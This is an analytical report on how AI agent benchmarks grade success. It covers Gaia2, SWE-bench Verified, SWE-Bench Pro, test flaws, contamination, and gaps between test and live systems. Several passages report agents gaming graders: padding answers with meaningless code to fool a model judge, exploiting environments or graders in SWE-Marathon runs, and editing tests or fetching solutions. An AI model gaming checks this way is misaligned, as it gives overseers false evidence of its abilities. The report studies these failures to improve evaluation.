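A scenario consists of a starting state and a graph of events. An arrow from one event to another means the second must wait for the first. Some events come from the user, such as the request, and others from the environment, such as an email that arrives after a minute. The graph also contains reference actions, the minimal set of state-changing actions that human annotators worked out for the task.

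The grader, which Froger and colleagues call a verifier, compares the agent's actions with this reference set. It ignores actions that only read, so an agent may open as many emails as it likes. For actions that write, it first checks that the agent used each tool exactly as often as the reference does. It then tries to pair every reference action o with an action m(o) of the agent, subject to four conditions:

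- Consistency: the two actions do the same thing. Exact fields, such as the ID of an email, must be identical, while a language model judges whether free text is equivalent.
- Causality: if o depends on an earlier reference action p, then m(p) must come before m(o). Independent actions can come in any order.
- Timing: if o is due a time Δ after p, the agent's delay must lie between Δ − 5 seconds and Δ + 25 seconds.
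- Completeness: every reference action has a partner.

The success condition is therefore no longer s_H ∈ S_G. Two runs that leave the phone in the same final state can get different grades if one took a detour.

### Ordering a cab after three minutes

In one timed task, the user tells the agent to message each colleague he is meeting today and ask who should order the cab. If nobody replies within three minutes, the agent should order one itself.

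Suppose the calendar lists two colleagues, Ana and Ben. The agent reads the calendar and contacts, steps the verifier ignores, and sends two chat messages. It then calls a tool that waits for a set time or until the next notification. The simulation skips ahead instead of running for three real minutes. Timed scenarios also include distracting events, so the agent might receive a message from someone else, which it must not mistake for a reply. If neither Ana nor Ben replies, the agent orders the cab and reports back to the user.

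The reference order is due 180 seconds after the messages, so the agent's order must come between 175 and 205 seconds after them. An agent that wakes on time but deliberates for another 40 seconds fails. An agent also fails if it sends a single group message, because the message count is wrong, or if it orders the cab before asking. It passes even if it reads through the user's private chats with his family while looking for Ben's number, although the user might object.

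### How far to trust the verifier

Froger and colleagues tested the verifier on 450 hand-labelled runs and compared it with a language model working alone, which judged each whole run against the same criteria.

| | Agreement with labels | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaia2's verifier | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Model judge alone | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.83 |

Precision is the share of accepted runs that deserved to pass, and recall is the share of deserving runs that the grader accepted. Almost half of the runs that the model judge accepted should have failed. By these figures, the model judge accepted roughly 100 bad runs, and the verifier accepted one or two.

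The labels record the verdict the verifier should have reached, so the test shows that the program applies its rule correctly, but not that a user would agree with the rule.

*OmnilingualGAIA2*, a later study from Meta (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the verifier can disagree with human judgment. It compared the verifier with the majority verdict of human annotators using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance. Kappa was at least 0.93 on the runs where the language model contributed to the verdict, but only 0.71 to 0.73 over all runs. Froger and colleagues' results correspond to a kappa of about 0.95. The new disagreements thus seem to come mostly from the fixed checks, such as counting actions, and much less from the language model's assessment of the text.

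Agents can also learn to fool the model that reads the text. When Froger and colleagues trained an agent with an early version of the verifier, the agent learned to fill its answers with meaningless code, which the model accepted. Adding a style check stopped this.

Replacing the original grader, Llama 3.3, with Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 3.7 lowered agreement only from 0.98 to 0.96. But some researchers now use much smaller graders, such as the nine-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026), so Gaia2 scores in different papers may come from different graders.

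### Scores, deadlines and noise

GPT-5 with high reasoning effort had the best overall score in the original results, 42.1%. That number averages seven splits, on which the two leading models did very differently:

| Split | What it tests | GPT-5 (high) | Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | Many changes in the right order | 69.2% | 62.1% |
| Search | Finding facts across apps | 79.6% | 60.6% |
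| Ambiguity | Noticing impossible or unclear requests | 51.9% | 27.3% |
| Adaptability | Reacting to replies and cancellations | 40.4% | 42.1% |
| Time | Acting at the right moment | 0.0% | 8.5% |
| Noise | Coping with tool failures and irrelevant events | 35.4% | 31.2% |
| Agent2Agent | Working through other agents | 17.9% | 32.5% |

GPT-5 scored zero on the timed tasks partly because it was too slow. When the researchers stopped the clock while the models were thinking, GPT-5's score rose to 34.4%, and that of Claude 4 Sonnet without extended thinking rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. So the extra reasoning that helps GPT-5 elsewhere makes it miss deadlines. Even with the clock stopped, both models still failed about two-thirds of the tasks or more. Some tasks also require several actions at nearly the same moment, which the standard harness can't perform, but allowing parallel calls changed the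 timed scores by less than two points.

A live service would probably do worse on deadlines than these figures suggest, because Froger and colleagues did not count server outages or rate limits against the agent.

The noise split makes tools fail at random, changes how agents have to call them, and adds irrelevant messages such as spam. On a subset of 160 scenarios, Claude 4 Sonnet scored 31.2% without noise, 35.0% with a little, 23.8% at the default level and 8.1% at the highest. The initial rise is within chance, but the later fall is not. An agent's score in a clean simulation therefore depends on how reliable its tools are, and a company can measure the reliability of the tools in its own systems.

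In June 2026, GPT-5 still led Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard*, but only because nobody had submitted a newer model since September 2025. Caciolai and colleagues tested three newer models, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on four of the benchmark's splits, leaving out the timed and noisy ones. They counted a scenario as solved if any of three attempts passed. Gemini scored lowest, at 62.2%. GPT-5 averaged 60.3% on the same four splits when scored on single attempts, so Gemini's result is not a 20-point gain over GPT-5's overall score of 42.1%. The comparison doesn't show that progress has stalled either, because the harnesses differed.

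These scores are for English. In ten other languages, the seven agents in the study scored 8.8 to 18.4 points lower. Caciolai and colleagues attribute about 55% of the drop to the agents themselves and most of the rest to faulty translations of the tasks.

Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Agentic Orchestration*, ran the same models on both benchmarks, using 128 Gaia2 scenarios from the execution, search, adaptability and time splits. These are some of their results with Gemini 3 Flash:

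| Harness | GAIA | Gaia2, four splits | Gaia2, timed tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, a plain loop of reasoning and tool calls | 69.1% | 46.9% | 25.0% |
| Mini-SWE, built for software repair | 75.2% | 29.7% | 25.0% |
| AOrchestra, which delegates to sub-agents | 76.4% | 39.8% | 18.8% |
| POrchestra, the researchers' own system | 78.2% | 53.9% | 37.5% |

The plain loop is the worst of the four harnesses on GAIA and the second best on Gaia2. A buyer choosing among the first three by GAIA score would pick AOrchestra, which is worse than the plain loop at acting on a changing phone. POrchestra with DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the best Gaia2 result in the study, 55.5%. Timed tasks are still the weakest split, or close to it, for nearly every combination of harness and model. The 37.5% score on timed tasks is well above anything from 2025, but it represents only 12 successes in 32 scenarios.

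### When a good run doesn't match the list

Gaia2's verifier doesn't allow for different actions that are equally good. For example, the phone has two messaging apps, Messages and Chats, and an agent that uses one when the reference uses the other fails, even if the text reaches the same friend. τ-bench has the same problem because it has a single target database. Both benchmarks deal with this by using requests that leave little open. In Gaia2's adaptability scenarios, for instance, the user tells the agent in advance what it may do if a friend proposes another time.

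In one task from the ambiguity split, the user asks for a yoga session every evening for six days and adds that the agent should ask him about any conflicts. Froger and colleagues required such a hint because users differ in how often they want to be asked questions. The run ends once the agent has reported the conflict, so the split doesn't test what the agent does with the user's reply. Real users often give no hint, and an assistant then has to judge whether a conflict is worth interrupting the user for.

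Agents that correct their own mistakes fail too. If an agent enters an appointment at the wrong place and then fixes it, the calendar ends up right but the number of actions is wrong. Froger and colleagues see this as an advantage, because getting something right the first time can matter for safety. Caciolai and colleagues see it as a measurement flaw, because agents fail for harmless corrections. Both views are reasonable. A wrong calendar entry that lasts two seconds does the user no harm, but a cab ordered to the wrong address and then cancelled may lead to a fee and waste a driver's time. The verifier fails the agent in both cases, so readers have to look at the runs themselves to learn how many of the failures would have bothered anyone.

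## Reading the success rule when an agent must repair software

A software repair is easier to check than most of a general assistant's work because a grader can run the code. The agent may change the program in any way, and the grader then tests whether the program behaves as it should. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is built on this idea, and most later benchmarks extend SWE-bench or try to correct it.

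### How SWE-bench sets and grades a task

Many open-source projects keep their code in repositories on the website GitHub. A user who finds a bug or wants a feature opens an issue there. A developer then proposes a change, called a pull request, which often contains both the repair and tests. A test is a short program that calls the code and checks the result. If the project's maintainers accept the change, they merge it.

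Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. Then they ran those tests with and without the repair and dropped every pull request for which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

The agent receives the text of the issue and the repository as it was before the repair, on average 438,000 lines of code in about 3,000 files. It doesn't see the tests. It submits a patch, which is a list of lines to add and remove. The grader applies the patch and runs two groups of tests:

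- F, the fail-to-pass tests, which failed before the developer's repair and passed after it. They check that the issue is resolved.
- P, the pass-to-pass tests, which passed both before and after. They check that the patch hasn't broken anything else.

r = 1 if every test in F and P passes, and 0 otherwise

The set of acceptable end states, S_G, therefore contains every version of the code that passes these tests. The agent's patch can differ completely from the gold patch, the human-written change that originally fixed the issue. This rule is far more permissive than that of τ-bench, which accepts a single final database.

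The rule's reliability depends on the tests, which developers wrote to check one particular repair. In 60% of the tasks, only one fail-to-pass test checks whether the problem is gone. A good patch can fail a test that relies on a detail of the developer's own solution, and a bad patch can pass if the tests don't cover the case that goes wrong. Neither fault mattered much at first, because Claude 2, the best model in the original study, resolved only 1.96% of the issues.

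### From 1,699 tasks to 500

By August 2024 the best agents scored 20%, and OpenAI suspected that many of the remaining tasks were impossible. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 Python developers reviewed 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue was and on whether the fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3 on either scale.

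One of the bad tasks comes from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user points out that a function ignores its `copy` option and asks whether he is missing something. The hidden test passes only if the function issues a warning that the option is no longer used, in the wording the developers agreed on in a discussion the agent can't see.

The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. Filtering removed 68.3% of the tasks and left roughly 540, from which OpenAI selected the 500 that make up SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on Verified. Verified contains more easy tasks (the developers estimated that 196 take under 15 minutes and only 45 take more than an hour), but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the filter had removed impossible tasks.

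Both questions the reviewers answered were about correct patches being wrongly failed. If a test would let a faulty patch through, a reviewer could say so only in an optional comment. The filter was therefore much better suited to removing tests that were too strict than tests that were too lenient.

### The audit of February 2026

The top score on Verified reached 80.9% in early 2026, only six points higher than half a year before. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the fault of the models or of the tasks. It took the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs, and had at least six software engineers review each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the result as percentages, which correspond to these numbers of tasks:

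| Main flaw | Share of the 138 | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Strict tests that enforce unstated details of the code | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests of behaviour the issue never mentions | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |
| Any material flaw | 59.4% | 82 |

The task pylint-4551 has a strict test. Pylint, a tool for checking Python code, includes a program that draws diagrams of a project's classes. A user complains that the diagrams leave out type hints, which are a programmer's declarations that a value is, for example, a string. The user wants the diagram to show "a : String".

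Suppose an agent finds the code that writes the labels, changes it to read the type hint, and gets the label the user asked for. The grader then loads the hidden test file, which imports a function called `get_annotation`. The developer wrote that function for his own repair, but the issue doesn't mention the function. If the agent put the same logic in a function with another name, the import fails and the agent fails the task, even though the diagram is correct.

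In sympy-18199, the tests cover work that nobody asked the agent to do. SymPy is a library for symbolic mathematics, and its function `nthroot_mod` looks for numbers x that satisfy

xⁿ ≡ a (mod p)

which means that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. The issue reports that the function misses the root x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. In the user's example, a = 17 × 17, n = 5 and p = 17. Both 0⁵ and 17 × 17 leave remainder 0, so 0 is a root, but the function doesn't return it. The repair takes a few lines. The original pull request, however, resolved three issues with the same function, and the tests check all three, while the agent sees only the third. OpenAI often saw models implement the described repair correctly and then fail on the other two.

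### What a score above 84% can mean

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 had trouble with, not to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. An agent that solved every other task but none of these would score 83.6%.

Models have since scored well above that. In *SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), an April 2026 discussion of OpenAI's post on the forum Hacker News, one reader pointed out that Anthropic reported 87.6% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 93.9% for its Mythos model. A score of 93.9% leaves about 30 failures. Even if all of them were on flawed tasks, Mythos must have passed about 52 of the 82.

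Part of the explanation is that a flawed task can sometimes still be solved. OpenAI describes the 82 flawed tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", and o3 may have solved some of them in a few of its 64 runs. An agent could guess the name `get_annotation` from the names of nearby functions. It could also notice the other weaknesses in `nthroot_mod` and repair them without being asked. Both would be signs of a capable programmer, though a cautious maintainer might prefer a smaller change to `nthroot_mod`.

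The other explanation is that the model had seen the answer. Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test tasks or their solutions, and it is hard to avoid here because the issues, repairs and tests are all public. OpenAI first noticed contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. Those tasks account for 6.2 points on the benchmark.

One of them, django-14725, concerns Django, a toolkit for building websites. The tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which isn't explicitly requested in the issue. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1 and decided to include it because "Hidden tests will check new behavior."

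The Django release notes describe a repair that nobody had written when the issue was reported. An agent that remembers those notes has help it would not have with a new bug in a company's own code. An employer might still call this knowledge expertise, since good Django programmers know the release notes too.

OpenAI then looked for contamination more systematically. For every task in Verified, it gave GPT-5 the solution and up to 15 turns to get task details out of three other models. All three produced some details. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function changed in a repair to the astronomy library Astropy, and reproduced a code comment from it word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of an issue and its patch when given only the task's identifier.

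These examples show that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how much that raised their scores. OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model had memorized, or how each did on the rest. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues compared results on issues fixed before and after the start of that year, and found little difference for most models. Claude 2, when given the files it needed to edit, resolved 4.87% of the older issues and 4.23% of the newer ones. With so few successes, the comparison was unlikely to reveal a modest effect, and the solutions have now been public for several more years.

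An agent can also find the answer during the test. A repository normally comes with its history, a record of every change. If that history runs past the date of the issue, it contains the gold patch. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, the research group Epoch AI guards against this in its own runs by deleting the later history and cutting off the network. Epoch now labels the benchmark "Flawed", after earlier estimating an error rate of 5 to 10%.

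Epoch also leaves out 16 tasks that don't run reliably on its machines, and OpenAI left out 23 when it tested GPT-5. Epoch calculates that leaving out its 16 hardly changes a typical score, so whether the tester removed the history is a bigger concern.

### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

Strict tests understate agents' ability, while incomplete tests overstate it. OpenAI's February audit could provide little evidence about incomplete tests because it examined only tasks that a model often failed.

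The grader runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so a patch can break something elsewhere and still pass. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, ran all of the projects' tests on patches from three agents that had passed tasks in Verified. On average, 7.8% of these patches failed.

Wang and colleagues then looked for errors that even the full set of tests would miss. They had a language model write new tests to distinguish the agent's patch from the gold patch, and found different results for 29.6% of the passing patches. A patch can behave differently from the gold patch and still be correct, so they examined 77 of these patches by hand and judged 22 to be certainly incorrect. From this they estimated that about 11% of all passing patches are wrong, which would inflate the agents' scores by around six points.

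The task sympy-22714 is a clear case. SymPy can create a geometric point without simplifying its coordinates first. A user who tried this with the coordinates 1 and 2 got an error that imaginary coordinates are not permitted, because a faulty check classified real coordinates as imaginary when simplification was off. The gold patch repairs the check. The agent CodeStory instead skipped the check whenever simplification was off. This removes the user's error and passes the tests, but SymPy now accepts points whose coordinates really are imaginary.

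Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, found a higher rate of wrong patches by making the tests themselves harder. Their method has two stages:

1. A language model writes new tests for the lines of code that the repair affects, especially lines that no existing test runs.
2. The model writes versions of the gold patch with deliberate, subtle mistakes. When a faulty version passes all the tests, the model writes another test to catch it.

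Yu and colleagues applied the new tests to 11,041 passing patches from the 30 best agents on Verified, and 2,184 (19.8%) failed. The leading agent's score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%, and its rank fell from first to fifth. In a hand-checked sample of 100 rejected patches, 47 contained faulty logic and 35 handled the main case but missed others.

An earlier project, UTBoost, also added tests written by a language model, but it rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches. The estimates of just under 1%, 11% and 20% depend on how thoroughly the researchers checked the patches and what they counted as wrong.

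django-10973 illustrates the second point. The issue asks for a change in how Django passes a database password to another program. The new method accepts only text, and the gold patch converts the password to text first. Twenty-five agent patches didn't, so they would fail if someone had stored the password as a number. Yu and colleagues count all 25 as incorrect. The issue, as they summarise it, doesn't mention passwords stored as numbers, so one could object that their new test enforces an unstated requirement, like the tests OpenAI complained about.

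They knew of this danger. They checked their tests by hand and corrected those tied to details of the gold patch, which affected 53 of the 500 tasks. Even without those 53 tasks, the new tests reject 15.2% of the passing patches. It seems safe to say that at least one passing patch in ten was wrong, and probably somewhat more.

Nor would a correct patch necessarily be one that the project's maintainers accept, since they also care about how it is written.

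### SWE-Bench Pro, recommended and withdrawn

When OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores in February 2026, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, had built it at the data company Scale AI to solve the known problems. It has 1,865 tasks, divided by who can see them:

- 731 are public.
- 858 are held back, so that researchers can later check whether models have become too closely fitted to the public ones.
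- 276 come from private code that Scale AI bought from start-ups. Only the scores are public.

The public tasks come from projects with copyleft licences, which can require anyone who reuses the code to share the result on the same terms. Deng and colleagues hoped this would discourage AI companies from training on the code. They also chose larger repairs, averaging 107 lines across four files, whereas 161 of the 500 tasks in Verified need only one or two lines. To prevent failures like pylint-4551, people added a list of requirements to each task and, where necessary, the names of the functions the tests call.

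GPT-5 scored 41.8% on the public tasks and 15.7% on the start-ups' private code. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42.7% and 9.1%. Contamination could explain some of this gap, but so could differences in difficulty between the two sets of projects, and the comparison can't separate them. The lower scores were probably more relevant to a company whose code is private.

The first warning came within a day of OpenAI's recommendation, in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post that reported an audit of 100 random tasks done with Claude's help. The most common problem it found was tests that barely checked the requested behaviour. In one task, users of the forum software NodeBB should be able to register with an invitation and no email address. Both tests supply an email address, so neither shows whether registration works without one.

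Another task had tests that only incorrect code could pass. Flipt, a tool for switching features of an app on and off, needed an operator that tells whether a value is absent from a list. The developers first implemented it backwards and later fixed it, but the benchmark took its tests from the earlier version. One test checks whether 3 is absent from the list 5, 3.14159, 4 and passes only if the operator returns "false".

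OpenAI came to a similar view in July 2026, after the best score on the public tasks had gone from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. (Some of that rise probably reflects more generous test settings, because Deng and colleagues' own table already has several 2025 models near or above 40%.) OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit. An automatic filter went through the tasks, the models' attempts and the records of their failures, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks for review. OpenAI then had these 286 reviewed in two ways:

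| Review | Broken tasks | Share of the 731 |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents investigate, a researcher decides | 200 | 27.4% |
| Five software engineers review each task | 249 | 34.1% |

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a broken task from the book catalogue Open Library. The task description asked for a single space but the hidden test expected two, so an agent that followed the instructions exactly would fail.

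OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation five months after making it. The true share could be higher, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag. The filter relies partly on records of failure, so it seems especially likely to miss tasks with lenient tests, which models seldom fail.

### Why 30% broken tasks don't set a ceiling of 70%

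An honest agent could score above 70% on a benchmark with 30% broken tasks, because a broken task can pass an incomplete patch. This happens when the task has low-coverage tests, OpenAI's term for tests that check too little. Other broken tasks fail good patches because their tests are too strict or instructions are missing.

Take an imaginary benchmark of 100 tasks, of which 30 are broken. Twenty have tests that are too strict and ten have tests that are too lenient. An agent does 80% of the tasks in each group properly. Suppose that half of its good patches happen to satisfy the strict tests, and that the lenient tests accept everything it submits:

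| Tasks | Number | Properly solved | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 70 | 56 | 56 |
| Too strict | 20 | 16 | 8 |
| Too lenient | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 74 |

The agent correctly solves 80% of the tasks but scores 74%, because of eight false fails and two false passes. Suppose a second agent is equally good at the sound tasks but passes all 20 strict tasks because it remembers their hidden details. It would score 86%, and its 12-point lead would come entirely from memory.

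The proportions are invented, except for the proportion with lenient tests, which roughly matches the engineers' count. The engineers chose low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of SWE-Bench Pro, or about 69 tasks. In the AI-assisted review, the figure was 4.1%.

The real scores also exceeded the supposed ceiling. A score of 80.3% is about 587 passed tasks. If the engineers were right that 249 tasks were broken, only 482 were sound, so at least 105 of the passes came from broken tasks. With the lower count of 200 broken tasks, at least 56 did. Lenient tests can account for some of these passes. If the engineers' figures are right, lucky guesses and memory must account for others, because only 69 tasks had low-coverage tests, fewer than the 105 passes to be explained.

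There is also some direct evidence of memorisation. Ganhotra (2026) notes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it reported signs of memorisation in a remark beside the model's Pro score. Anthropic's launch of Claude Opus 4.7 included a similar footnote for both Verified and Pro. The copyleft licences evidently did not keep the tasks out of training data.

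Pro was a much harder benchmark than Verified, but Yu and colleagues' stricter tests suggest that its own tests were no better at catching wrong patches. Under the stricter tests, scores on a sample of 150 Pro tasks fell by 16.5 points on average, compared with 14.6 on Verified. The sample included only tasks that at least one agent had passed, so the fall across the whole benchmark would be smaller.

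A reader who has only a Pro score can't correct it by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. Separate scores for the sound tasks would help, but Ganhotra points out that OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks.

### What replaced them by late 2026

Ofir Press, one of SWE-bench's creators, answered OpenAI's criticism in the Hacker News discussion. He agreed that Verified was saturated, meaning that the best score, then 93.9%, left little room for improvement. He wrote that this eventually happens to every benchmark and that his team had already built successors. He added that anyone who had not yet reached 93.9% still had room to improve.

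Saturation is a milder complaint than OpenAI's, because a saturated benchmark can still have measured ability correctly as scores rose. OpenAI claimed that gains on Verified increasingly depended on how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. If so, a rise from 80% to 90% might mean little. Press's reply doesn't address this claim, but he is surely right that a model scoring 40% on Verified is worse at repairing software than one scoring 90%, because neither memorization nor flawed tests could plausibly produce so large a gap.

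*Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey of the field, lists successors in Java and other languages, and some in which the issue includes a picture. Other successors change the success rule or the source of the tasks.

Within six months, the testing firm Artificial Analysis twice replaced one of the three benchmarks it averages in its Coding Agent Index. The version history in its *Coding Agent Index Methodology* starts in May 2026 with a set of hard tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. In June the firm replaced them with DeepSWE because, according to The Decoder, some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. The change raised GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex harness, from 65 to 76 points on the index, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 73. In October the firm replaced DeepSWE with FrontierCode.

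FrontierCode comes from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes the current version, which appeared on 27 October. The 132 tasks are private, and open-source maintainers wrote the grading criteria. A patch scores zero if it fails any criterion marked as blocking, and otherwise scores between 70% and 100%, depending on the remaining criteria.

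Claude Opus 5.5 leads Cognition's results with 45.5%. This score is an average that includes partial credit, whereas a SWE-bench score is the share of tasks completed. If every patch that passed the blocking checks scored 100%, the agent passed them in 45.5% of its attempts. If each scored only 70%, it passed them in 0.455 / 0.7 = 65%. The true share lies between these two figures, so the score isn't directly comparable to a pass rate from another benchmark.

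Graders have also begun to check how the agent got its result. In FrontierCode, agents may use the internet, but a program and a language model check their trajectories, and a run scores zero if the agent looked up the original repair. The index uses a similar check for Terminal-Bench 4.1, another of its three benchmarks. A language model reads the full trajectory of every passing run, and the run is failed if the agent edited the tests or fetched the solution.

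*SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of 20 very long tasks, shows why such checks are needed. Agents tried to exploit the environment or the grader in 13.8% of runs. As of June 2026, agents solved fewer than 30% of the tasks.

Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* tries to solve the problem of pylint-4551 by fitting the tests to the agent's patch, whereas SWE-Bench Pro tells the agent which names and details the tests expect. SWE-Bench Pro's instructions can become very long as a result. Snorkel AI shows one of about 6,000 characters with 39 references to the code, unlike any request a colleague would write. Senior SWE-Bench gives short instructions in ordinary language. After the agent submits its patch, a second agent writes the tests, following recipes from human experts, so the first agent can choose any function name. Because these tests depend on a language model, the grader can make new mistakes.

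Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) aims to test models on code they have not seen, so it takes its tasks from the private code of real companies, including work such as billing and tax calculations. The best result in September was 38.8%, for Claude Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness. This is far below the 93.9% on Verified and probably closer to what a company would see on difficult work in its own code. But the benchmark's 640 runs cover only ten tasks, each attempted eight times by each of eight systems, so a single task accounts for ten percentage points of a system's score.

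Private tasks protect against contamination, but they also prevent the kind of outside audit that exposed the faults in Verified and Pro. Because those tasks were public, researchers could run 11,041 old patches against new tests, and a forum user could find the backwards test in Flipt. Nobody outside OpenAI can audit "Expert-SWE" this way. OpenAI reported a score of 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on this internal benchmark without describing how it chose or checked the tasks. Ganhotra proposes publishing every score, including those from private benchmarks, with a record of what reviewers checked and removed, which unstated details the tests require, and what the developers did about leaks. Where part of a benchmark is cleaner than the rest, he wants a second score for that part.

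## Comparing the test environment with the live system

Even when an agent does well on sound, private repair tasks, it has done so in a copy of a repository that nobody else was using. The company that wants to use the agent has customers, engineers who release their own changes, and payments it cannot reverse. A reader can identify such differences between a test environment and a live system by asking seven questions.

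### Seven questions about two state spaces

WebArena's transition function has two inputs, the current state and the agent's action. A live system needs a third, and the agent sees it less clearly:

s′ = T(s, a, u)

o = O(s_old, n)

Here s′ is the next state, s the current one and a the agent's action. The new input u is every change to the system caused in the meantime by other people, other programs and the passage of time. The agent's observation o describes s_old, the state at the moment of measurement, which may be a minute out of date. The observation also contains noise n, such as missing logs, failed calls and unrelated alerts. For τ-bench's shop database, u and n are empty and s_old equals s.

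Two of the questions concern u (who else changes the state, and does time pass) and two concern o (what can the agent see, and do its tools fail). Two more ask whether anything leads back to an earlier state. The last asks what belongs in s at all. These are the answers for three benchmarks and for the shop's website, running as a cloud service:

| Question | τ-bench, retail and airline | GAIA | SWE-bench | Live cloud service |
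|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who else changes the state? | Nobody; the customer only talks | Website owners | Nobody | Customers, engineers, automatic controls, suppliers |
| Can the tester reset it? | Yes, with a fresh database | The questions and files, but not the web | Yes, to the code before the repair | Code and settings, but not orders or payments |
| What can the agent see? | Records its tools return, and the customer's messages | Public pages and attached files | The issue and the whole repository, but not the tests | Alerts, logs and measurements, often late or incomplete |
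| Do tools fail? | Only by rejecting invalid calls | Yes, when pages vanish or sites block the agent | Not by design, though some tests are unreliable | Yes, often because of the fault under repair |
| Does time pass? | No | Pages change between runs | No | Yes; queues grow and faults spread |
| Can an action be undone? | Some changes block later ones, but none outlasts the run | Hardly matters, since agents only read | Yes, until the agent submits | A release can, but a lost order or a leaked password can't |
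| Where does the environment end? | At the database and one customer | Nowhere definite | At one copy of a repository, if the tester cuts off the network | At other companies' systems, and beyond |

The columns can't be ranked from artificial to realistic, because the most realistic benchmark differs from row to row. GAIA uses the real web, which makes it the most lifelike of the three benchmarks in several rows, but its agents can do almost no damage. τ-bench is artificial in nearly every row, but its agents have to change records, which GAIA never requires. Which rows matter depends on the agent's intended job. For example, the row on undoing actions matters for an agent that issues refunds but not for one that only summarises logs.

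The first row is probably the most important for an agent that changes things. Suppose release 41 slows down the shop's checkout page. The agent reads the logs and decides to return to the previous release, but while it is reading, an engineer restores release 40. The agent's command, "return to the previous release", now reinstates release 41. In a test where only the agent acts, the same command would restore release 40.

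The rows on resetting and undoing are easy to confuse. A tester resets the environment from outside, between runs. Undoing happens during a run, while the consequences of the mistake are still spreading, and removing the cause may not be enough. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of failures in running services, includes such a case in a hotel-booking application. It sets each internal request to time out after 50 milliseconds and retry up to 30 times. Under a load of 3,000 requests per second, a brief shortage of processing power makes the requests time out together, and the retries keep the system overloaded after the shortage has ended. The service therefore stays broken even if an agent correctly finds and removes the original trigger.

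### The same models on simulated and real websites

Website agents offer the easiest comparison, because the same model can work on a simulated shop and on a real one. Miyai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *WebChoreArena*, wrote 532 tedious tasks for four of WebArena's simulated sites, such as adding up the comments on the top 40 posts in a forum. They also wrote 70 chores for real websites. Three models did both:

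| Model | Simulated sites, 532 tasks | Real sites, 70 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 31.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.8% | 24.3% |
| GPT-4o | 3.4% | 5.7% |

GPT-5 and Gemini each scored about two-thirds as high on real sites as in simulation. With 70 tasks, the standard error of GPT-5's result is about 5.5 percentage points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain its 17-point drop. GPT-4o scored higher on real sites than in simulation, but the difference means little because it completed only four tasks there.

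The comparison still doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the websites, because the tasks were different and the 70 chores may have been harder. On the simulated sites, the agents also had written tips about each site, such as where the shop lists past orders. A user's agent would seldom have these on an unfamiliar site. Miyai and colleagues add that real pages changed so often that they had trouble verifying answers, and that many sites blocked the agents. When a site blocks an agent, the user's chore goes undone even if the agent could have completed it.

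Live websites sometimes block automated visitors, which no shop in WebArena or τ-bench does. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) tested 555 merchants' websites with two programs that openly identified themselves as automated. At 105 of the sites (18.9%), neither program could read the home page. The share was 29% for retail sites and 43% for the 35 travel sites. The merchants were publicly named clients of two payment processors, so they aren't a random sample of the web. An assistant working in its user's own browser may also be blocked less often.

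Even a page the agent can read may lack information it needs. In one of the researchers' cases, a resort listed a nightly rate and said it included a mandatory charge, but didn't mention tax. An agent with a fixed budget couldn't tell from the page whether the stay was affordable. Among 330 merchants with online stores, the researchers could determine the full price at only 18. τ-bench's customers and policies leave no such gaps, because a task whose price couldn't be determined would have no single correct outcome.

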